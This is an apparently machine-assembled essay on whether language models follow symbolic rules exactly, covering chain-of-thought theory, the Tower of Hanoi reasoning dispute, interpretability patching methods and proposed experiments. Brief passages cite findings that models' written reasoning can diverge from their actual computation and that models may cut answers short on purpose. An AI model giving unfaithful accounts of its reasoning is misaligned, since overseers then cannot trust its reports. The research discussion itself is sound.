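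Work on larger vision models also suggests that separating the factors is not enough. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) reports that models designed to separate properties such as shape and colour have an "extremely limited" ability to handle new combinations of them. Models that represent each object separately did better.

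In the word2vec example, the new combination never gets a suitable vector, while in the dot experiment it gets one that the later layers process incorrectly. DISCOVER could help show which explanation fits the hedgehog case. Researchers could fit the formula to familiar combinations, compute the vector for "hedgehog" as an object, and insert it into the network. If the network then described the sentence correctly, the fault would lie in how it encodes new combinations. If the mistake remained even though the same procedure worked for familiar words, the fault would more likely lie in the later processing.

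## Reasoning written out in text

A language model that answers immediately has one pass through its layers to work out the answer. If it first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, each new token starts another pass that can use all the text before it, so the text serves as a memory outside the network. Developers now train "reasoning models", such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought before they answer. These models might follow rules more exactly in writing than any model does within a single pass.

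### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what the written steps add. Without them, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, TC⁰ excludes some simple tasks that require many steps in sequence, such as tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups while someone repeatedly swaps them, or deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

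These limits apply as the input grows. A particular model may manage 20 swaps or 200, but no fixed number of layers is enough for every number of swaps. The effect of writing depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not the one-way streets |
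| About n | Every task like the cups, with a fixed set of possible states |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

With no limit on the steps, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

Suppose a program sets v1 = 7, v2 = v1, v3 = v2 and so on up to v200, with other chains mixed in, and a model must give the value of v200. A model that follows one link per layer cannot reach the 7 in 80 layers. If it instead doubles the distance each round, finding the variable two links back from every line, then four, then eight, it covers 200 links in eight rounds. But a long enough chain needs more than any fixed number of rounds, and under the same conjectures no other method avoids this. Some problems don't allow such a shortcut. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes, in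 describing earlier work, that for these problems the number of layers would have to grow in proportion to the number of steps. A model that writes "v200 = v199, v199 = v198" and continues down to 7 needs only one lookup per step, so it is limited by the length of the text rather than the number of layers.

The proof shows what some transformer could do, not what training produces, and it relies on idealised attention. To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer has to find what it last wrote in a given memory cell. Merrill and Sabharwal represent cell number x by the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if the cell numbers are equal and less than 1 otherwise. For cells 100 and 101, it is only about 5 billionths below 1. Idealised attention picks the best match however small the margin. A real attention head would have to multiply the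 difference by about two billion to score the right cell 10 points higher than its neighbour.

### Model and text as one system

Written text has much of what Newell and Simon required of a symbol system. It consists of distinct patterns that combine into expressions, and the model creates and copies these expressions, although it can only add text, not erase it. The theorem shows that a transformer and its text can form an exact symbol system, but trained models come less close to being one.

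Writing out a token removes the small errors in the vectors that led to it. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) suggests that this is why models are perfectly accurate on short tasks.

The model still chooses each new token by probability, and wrong tokens stay in the text along with right ones. Content can also influence the choice, which would explain why o1 still decoded probable messages more accurately than improbable ones. The text therefore serves as an exact memory, while the model that processes it is approximate. A person working with pencil and paper is in a similar position, and both the person and the model can reread their work and correct it. The whole system remains approximate by Smolensky's criterion, because a symbolic description would not predict which step goes wrong.

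Some new models may work differently. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth" and is less tied to sequential reasoning. If the name means that the model runs the same layers several times, the number of layers is no longer a fixed limit. But the intermediate results would then stay as vectors, without the correction that tokens provide.

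### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known test of whether written reasoning follows rules reliably, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). It used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

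Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than their ordinary counterparts on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm to carry out did not help. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, and it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

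*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

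The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases. The objection about length explains less of the failure. By Lawsen's own estimate, the output limit would allow 12 or 13 disks, well above the point of collapse. Shojaee and colleagues add that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model shortening its output to save space would stop there, not make an illegal move. Asking for a program is also a different test, because it shows that a model knows the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but leaves the execution to a computer.

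Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution is long but repetitive, since two pairs can cross and one pair can return each time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Length and the difficulty of finding a solution are therefore separate obstacles, and the Tower of Hanoi mainly tests the first.

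### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

Raju and Netrapalli offer an explanation that requires no breakdown of reasoning. In their model, small errors in attention accumulate over the text until one exceeds the threshold at which the wrong token wins. In the simplest version of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)),

where r measures the noise per token. With r = 0.0001, this compares as follows with a model that has the same chance of error at every step, chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

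| Length | Errors that accumulate | Fixed chance of error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy stays almost perfect and then drops quickly, although the model uses the same method throughout. In about 200,000 prompts to three reasoning models, the full formula, which has two adjustable numbers, fitted the results well on most of eight tasks, which included a Tower of Hanoi with randomly relabelled disks and a simple rule for choosing each move. The good fit is only moderate evidence that attention is the cause, because other curves have a similar shape and the study measured accuracy, not attention. Gemini 2.5 Flash also multiplied more accurately with each digit labelled by place value than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without labels. This supports the explanation more directly, because the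 labels should make each digit easier for attention to find.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked when the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that without that instruction, the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, the model departs from exact rule following in another way besides noise, because a program would apply one method to all lengths.

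### Where reasoning models stood in 2026

Newer models can solve larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle and checked every solution with a program. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, while the other four broke down at lower difficulty. The average success rate still dropped sharply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty.

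Sudden drops in accuracy are weak evidence of heuristics, though Utsho and colleagues treat them as a sign of it, assuming that a real algorithm would degrade gradually. If a model gets each Hanoi move right 99.5% of the time, it solves 86% of puzzles with 5 disks, 28% with 8 and less than 1% with 10, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. Their better evidence is that success on one puzzle did not carry over to others. GPT-5 Pro handled logical constraints up to the sixth level but solved only the easiest Sudoku. Formatting errors could also explain the Sudoku result, since the answer had to be a string of 81 characters and any such error counted as a failure.

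Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks that require tracking a changing state. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. On one test, models scored 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with tools. Training them on reasoning of the ideal length added less than 3 percentage points, which Yiu attributes to a limit of the architecture, though a different kind of training might still work. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that written steps are enough for such tasks in an idealised transformer, so a limit of the architecture would have to come from imprecise attention.

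All these tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, so the thresholds may already be out of date. The tests also don't measure reasoning in general. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the Apple result with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026. These tasks differ because a mathematician can discard a bad idea and try another, while a list of 1,023 moves must be correct at every step.

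### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Written reasoning could be a record of the model's computation or a plausible account produced alongside it. The architecture partly settles which. Later passes can use both the earlier tokens and the vectors computed at their positions, but a vector from layer 40 can affect only the layers above 40. A result can return to the first layer only as a token, so any computation with more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through the written tokens. Each token carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. But the model may not use the tokens in the way a reader would understand them, and on easy problems it may not need them at all.

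The Apple results agree with this. On the simplest puzzles, ordinary models matched or outperformed reasoning models, and Claude often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually reached the right solution late, after several wrong attempts. This suggests that the text helped on medium puzzles, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its content from that of the extra computation that came with it. Shojaee and colleagues also cite work that found discrepancies between written reasoning and final answers, including the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues.

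Changing the written steps is a more direct test. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly withstand such changes. A model that still gets the right answer after someone corrupts a step may have corrected the step, or may never have relied on it. The same study found that the changes significantly affected how efficiently the models reasoned. This favours the first explanation, since text that the model ignored would not have this effect. The study also found that the models were sensitive to style, which would not affect an exact procedure.

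In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (September 2026), Jeong, Hwang and colleagues looked for written reasoning steps in the internal states of three open models. They divided the models' mathematical reasoning into eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deduction, arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts. GPT-5 labelled the passages, and its labels matched the majority of human annotators in 76% of a sample. The researchers then trained probes to recognise each operation from a model's vectors. They measured how often a probe scored a passage with the operation higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. For Qwen3-8B, the probes reached 94%, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw only which words the passage contained and 72% for one that saw only the passage's position.

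The same word also had different vectors in different operations, most clearly in the middle to late layers. When Jeong and colleagues prevented the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the token's vector matched the passage's operation less well, so the model prepares for an operation partly from what it has just written. The probes worked almost as well on passages with factual errors as on correct passages from the same failed solutions (96% and 97%). The internal state therefore seems to represent the kind of step largely regardless of whether the model carries it out correctly.

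Jeong and colleagues call this a "faithful" correspondence between the text and its internal representation, but it is not evidence that the text accurately describes the computation. The classifier they used for comparison ignored word order, so the probes may partly detect what kind of sentence the model is writing. Jeong and colleagues also did not test whether changing these representations alters the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, a probe of this kind would probably have detected arithmetic, even though the model had added the numbers in a different way.

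## Experiments that would tell approximate from exact rule following

An intervention can change a model's answer just as a symbolic rule predicts even if the model does not normally use that rule. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the part of the internal state to change. A model has a fixed number of attention heads, but a variable may occupy only certain directions within a vector, and there are infinitely many directions to try. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, uses training to find directions where patching gives the answers that a proposed algorithm predicts, and it can find them even if the model does not normally use that algorithm.

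### A patch that creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a tiny network. It stores an input x in three units as (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit.

The output therefore equals the input x, which the third unit passes on. The first unit also holds x but cannot affect the output. The second unit is always 0, although a different value could change the output.

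Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Changing the third unit to 5 works, but so does patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This patch adds 2 to each of them, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It moves information from a unit that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally inactive.

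Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, which had to supply the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives some milk to someone. Earlier research had traced the answer, "Mary", to attention heads and found no significant role for the feed-forward network in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched that network anyway for a direction that records which name comes first, and searched the residual stream for comparison. They then patched each direction from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name this removed. Above 100%, the model on average preferred the wrong name.

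| What the experimenters patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The inactive part is what the relevant later components cannot read. Removing it barely changed the effect in the residual stream but eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward network. When Makelov and colleagues replaced that network's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect did not depend on anything the network had learned.

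In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They show that removing the inactive part is a faulty test, because the third unit of the tiny network also fails it. Part of that unit's direction cannot affect the output, yet removing that part changes the result of the patch from 5 to 1.8. They also consider the direction in the feed-forward network the result of a failed search, since patching it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time.

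Their criticism of the test is correct, but the rest of the evidence doesn't depend on it. Patching all three units of the tiny network gives 5, as it should, but patching the whole feed-forward vector in GPT-2 did not weaken the model's preference at all. The low success rate is a weaker objection because several components often contribute to one answer, so a direction that removes nearly half the preference could look like an important part of the mechanism.

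Other methods also have this problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention produce internal states unlike those the model normally has. One was a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's experiment with binding vectors. Such a state is harmless if the later layers ignore what is unusual about it, but it can also activate pathways that the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the earlier findings are wrong. But the problem is hard to avoid when testing claims about symbols. If a variable is independent of the rest of the state, researchers should be able to set it to any value, but testing this means creating combinations that may never occur naturally.

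### Any algorithm in almost any network

Alignment search usually allows only linear maps, which rotate the model's vectors so that each variable gets its own set of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm with any network that meets five conditions:

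1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough layers in sequence, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third conditions show why this is possible. If each input can be identified from the network's internal state, the map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the intervention, and select an internal state that produces that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

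The experiments went further than the theorem, because flexible maps also succeeded on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. They scored each map by how often the model gave the algorithm's answer after a patch. A language model with 410 million weights began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even when the weights were still random. Maps also aligned the algorithm with two smaller models that never learned the task.

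A high score with a flexible map is therefore no evidence that a model follows a symbolic rule, exactly or approximately. It also doesn't show where the variables are. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains more generally that two systems can respond exactly alike to corresponding interventions without this showing which part of one represents a given variable of the other.

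### Restricting the map and trying new cases

One remedy is to keep the map linear. In Sutter and colleagues' language model, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which suggests that the score measured something about the model. But they could not give a formal reason to prefer linear maps, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. A linear map could also miss an exact variable that a model stores in a nonlinear form.

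The other remedy is to test the map on cases that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed. Wu and colleagues, in their reply to Makelov, also insist on many training examples and separate test examples. This catches maps that memorise, but not every misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still had its effect.

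*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but argues that a good explanation must also predict behaviour in new situations and after further learning. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child has learned this as a general procedure and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the child's internal state represents at best sameness within a limited domain.

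*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. In one task, a model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The researchers found the relevant variables inside the model using prices in dollars, then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency sign. For each new prompt, they copied the variables into familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had for the new prompt, they predicted that this answer was right. Across five tasks, the method scored an average of 13.84% higher than earlier methods on a standard measure of how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

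This is good evidence that the variables describe how the model works, because the researchers had found them before making the predictions, but it is not evidence that the mechanism is exact. The irrelevant changes lowered the models' accuracy, so either the mechanism was inexact or the models sometimes failed to use it, and a map can pass both safeguards without settling which.

### What three hypotheses predict

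Telling the three hypotheses apart requires tests for which they predict different results. The first is that the model has exact symbols but is noisy, meaning that it applies the same operation to all values and occasionally fails for reasons unrelated to those values. The second is that its symbols are approximate, and the third is that it relies on heuristics.

| Test | Exact but noisy symbols | Approximate symbols | Heuristics |
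|---|---|---|---|
| New fillers | Same error rate as with familiar ones | More errors as fillers become less familiar | No change where the heuristic still applies, failure elsewhere |
| New formats | Same error rate, and later layers read the variable in the same way | Some loss of accuracy, and patches between formats work only partly | Failure if the format removes the cue |
| More variables | More errors as memory fills up, whatever the items are | Extra errors between items with similar content or positions | Sudden failure when the cue no longer identifies one item |
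| Longer chains | Decline that follows from the error rate per step | Similar decline, but faster with unfamiliar content | Failure beyond the lengths that the shortcut covers |
| Swapping a role while keeping its filler | Answer changes correctly for all fillers | Answer usually changes, but less reliably for some fillers | Answer often stays the same or changes only for familiar pairs |
| Removing content that leaks into variables | No change | Fewer errors that depend on content | Lower accuracy, if the content was the cue |

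As in the behavioural tests, the predictions assume the model can read the new material. A large enough set of heuristics could also pass any fixed list of tests, so researchers should choose cases where the likely heuristics give wrong answers.

Some existing results fall short of these tests. Function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal across formats, but this does not rule out the first hypothesis, which requires only the part that later layers read to be the same. McCoy and colleagues' edits swap roles successfully about nine times in ten, but deciding between the first two hypotheses would require sorting the failures by word and subtracting the errors the model makes without edits. In the last test, removing part of a vector may itself create an unnatural state, a risk that Grant and colleagues describe.

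### Errors that depend on content

A decline in accuracy as tasks get longer is not enough to tell approximate from exact rule following. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of completing every step correctly is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, for 10 steps and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, for 100 steps. The same decline would occur whether the errors came from noise in an exact operation or from an operation that is itself approximate.

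Now compare two invented models on single steps with familiar and unfamiliar items.

| | Errors on familiar items | Errors on unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% |
| Model B | 2% | 9% |

The first hypothesis predicts that errors do not depend on familiarity, which is true of Model A but not of Model B. A test that mixes familiar and unfamiliar items could miss Model B's dependence on familiarity unless the errors are sorted by item. On chains with five familiar and five unfamiliar items, Model B would be right 56.4% of the time, and a third model with the same average error rate, 5.5% on every item, would be right 56.8% of the time.

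Even this difference could come from misreading the items rather than from an approximate rule. If Model B misread 7% of the unfamiliar items and then applied an exact operation with 2% noise, it would make errors on about 8.9% of them. The researcher should therefore also ask the model to copy each item. If it miscopies 7%, misreading is enough to explain the difference. If it copies all of them correctly, the problem more likely lies in the operation.

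The number of trials matters too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 9% at the usual level of significance, a researcher needs about 165 items of each kind. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% takes about 3,800. Equal scores on a small test can therefore only limit how much a model's performance might depend on content, and cannot establish that it follows the rule exactly.

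Wrong answers are also informative. If noise makes the model retrieve the wrong item, it should be no more likely to retrieve a plausible item than an implausible one. GPT-4's wrong decoding of a cipher was fluent, so its errors favored plausible text. Heuristics would tend to concentrate errors in particular kinds of input. A model that always fails on 2% of sentence patterns and never on the rest has the same average accuracy as Model A on familiar items, but its errors are predictable.

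A language model ordinarily computes the same probabilities each time it receives the same prompt. So unless an error comes from sampling the next token, "noise" must mean that the error depends on details of the prompt in a way that follows no pattern the researcher can find. A researcher who tests only whether errors depend on familiarity may call them random when they actually depend on word length or the position of a comma. Researchers therefore need to vary a wide range of irrelevant features to support a strong claim that the model follows a rule exactly.

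### A transfer test with the rules fixed in advance

Researchers can easily find a success if they choose among the many possible directions, layers and comparisons after seeing the results. An August 2026 study by Shan restricted these choices unusually strictly. Its one success that held up was transferring the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters in Qwen2.5-7B. The intervention subtracts one internal state from another and adds the difference elsewhere, so it has no flexible map that could learn to solve the task.

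Before examining the causal data, Shan fixed the 36 comparisons, the pairing of integers and letters, the control interventions, the rule for choosing layers and the criteria for success. Shan then used a first round of data to select two adjacent layers, which had to come before the layer where the answer itself began to transfer, and could not access the second round of data until this choice was final. To enter the causal test, a comparison needed at least 14 correct answers out of 16 on each of its four basic tasks. Comparisons that did not qualify still counted as failures when Shan corrected for the number of tests, so dropping them could not make the remaining results look stronger.

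A comparison also had to pass on 12 measures, which covered both directions of transfer and included tests against 32 random vectors and a wrong operation. For each measure, Shan reversed the sign of the effect in every possible subset of the 16 pairs of states (65,536 subsets) and counted how often the resulting average was at least as large as the real one. On the weakest measure this happened 13 times, a probability of about 0.0002, or 0.007 after correction for all 36 comparisons.

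The effect was moderate. On average, the transferred vector closed 55% of the gap between the model's normal preference for the "next" answer and its preference when asked for the "previous" one. Random vectors closed about 3%, but vectors for a wrong operation closed 29%, so Shan does not attribute the whole effect to the intended operation. A wrong operation might close part of the gap by making the "next" answer less likely, without making the "previous" one more likely. The intended operation's advantage over the wrong one was also more than twice as large in one direction of transfer as in the other.

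Shan repeated the surviving comparison with different software and got the same estimates. This checks the code but adds no evidence about other models or data. The plan was also in a private record rather than a public registry. Shan declines to conclude that the result holds for other models or for all operations and domains, that the model preserves algebraic relations, or that it has a universal internal language.

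The experiment is more useful as a model for future work than as evidence for exact symbols. Shan's 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from 46% to 65%. The interval comes from resampling the 16 pairs, so its width implies that the effect varied between them with a standard deviation of roughly 20 percentage points. This variation might mean that the operation depends on the particular number or letter, as an approximate one would, or it might reflect differences in how confident the model was to begin with. A follow-up could predict in advance which items should have weaker effects and check whether the model makes more errors on them.

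### Measurements for a human-like mechanism

None of these tests alone would show that a mechanism is human-like. For example, Model B might make most of its errors on words that take up several tokens, while people have trouble with words that are hard to pronounce. Content would then affect both the model and people, but in different ways. To detect such differences, researchers would have to give people and models the same items and compare their results item by item.

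Agreement on which items are hard must also exceed what accuracy alone produces. If two solvers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. The comparison also needs an upper limit, which researchers can estimate by measuring how well one group of people's results predict another's. When both solvers are wrong, giving the same wrong answer is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than simply failing on the same item, although shared errors can have other causes.

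A model that answers with one token runs the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, so researchers need a substitute for response time. They could use the layer at which the right answer becomes the most likely or, for reasoning models, the number of tokens written before the answer. Either measure would have to predict human response times among items of similar length, familiarity and accuracy.

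*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that an explanation should predict what a system does after it learns more. Researchers could therefore also teach people and a model the same new relation from the same examples and compare which untaught cases each extends it to. In the example of the child, a model that had learned the task with shapes and faces should succeed and fail with arrows in the same cases as people.

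Finally, conditions that impair people should impair the model in corresponding ways. Researchers cannot patch a variable in a person's mind, but they can ask someone to remember a list of digits while judging syllogisms. If this made people rely more on whether a conclusion is believable, researchers could weaken the model's binding mechanism and check whether its errors also follow believability more closely. A model that matched people under normal conditions but made random errors when its binding was weakened would probably be reaching the same answers in a different way.
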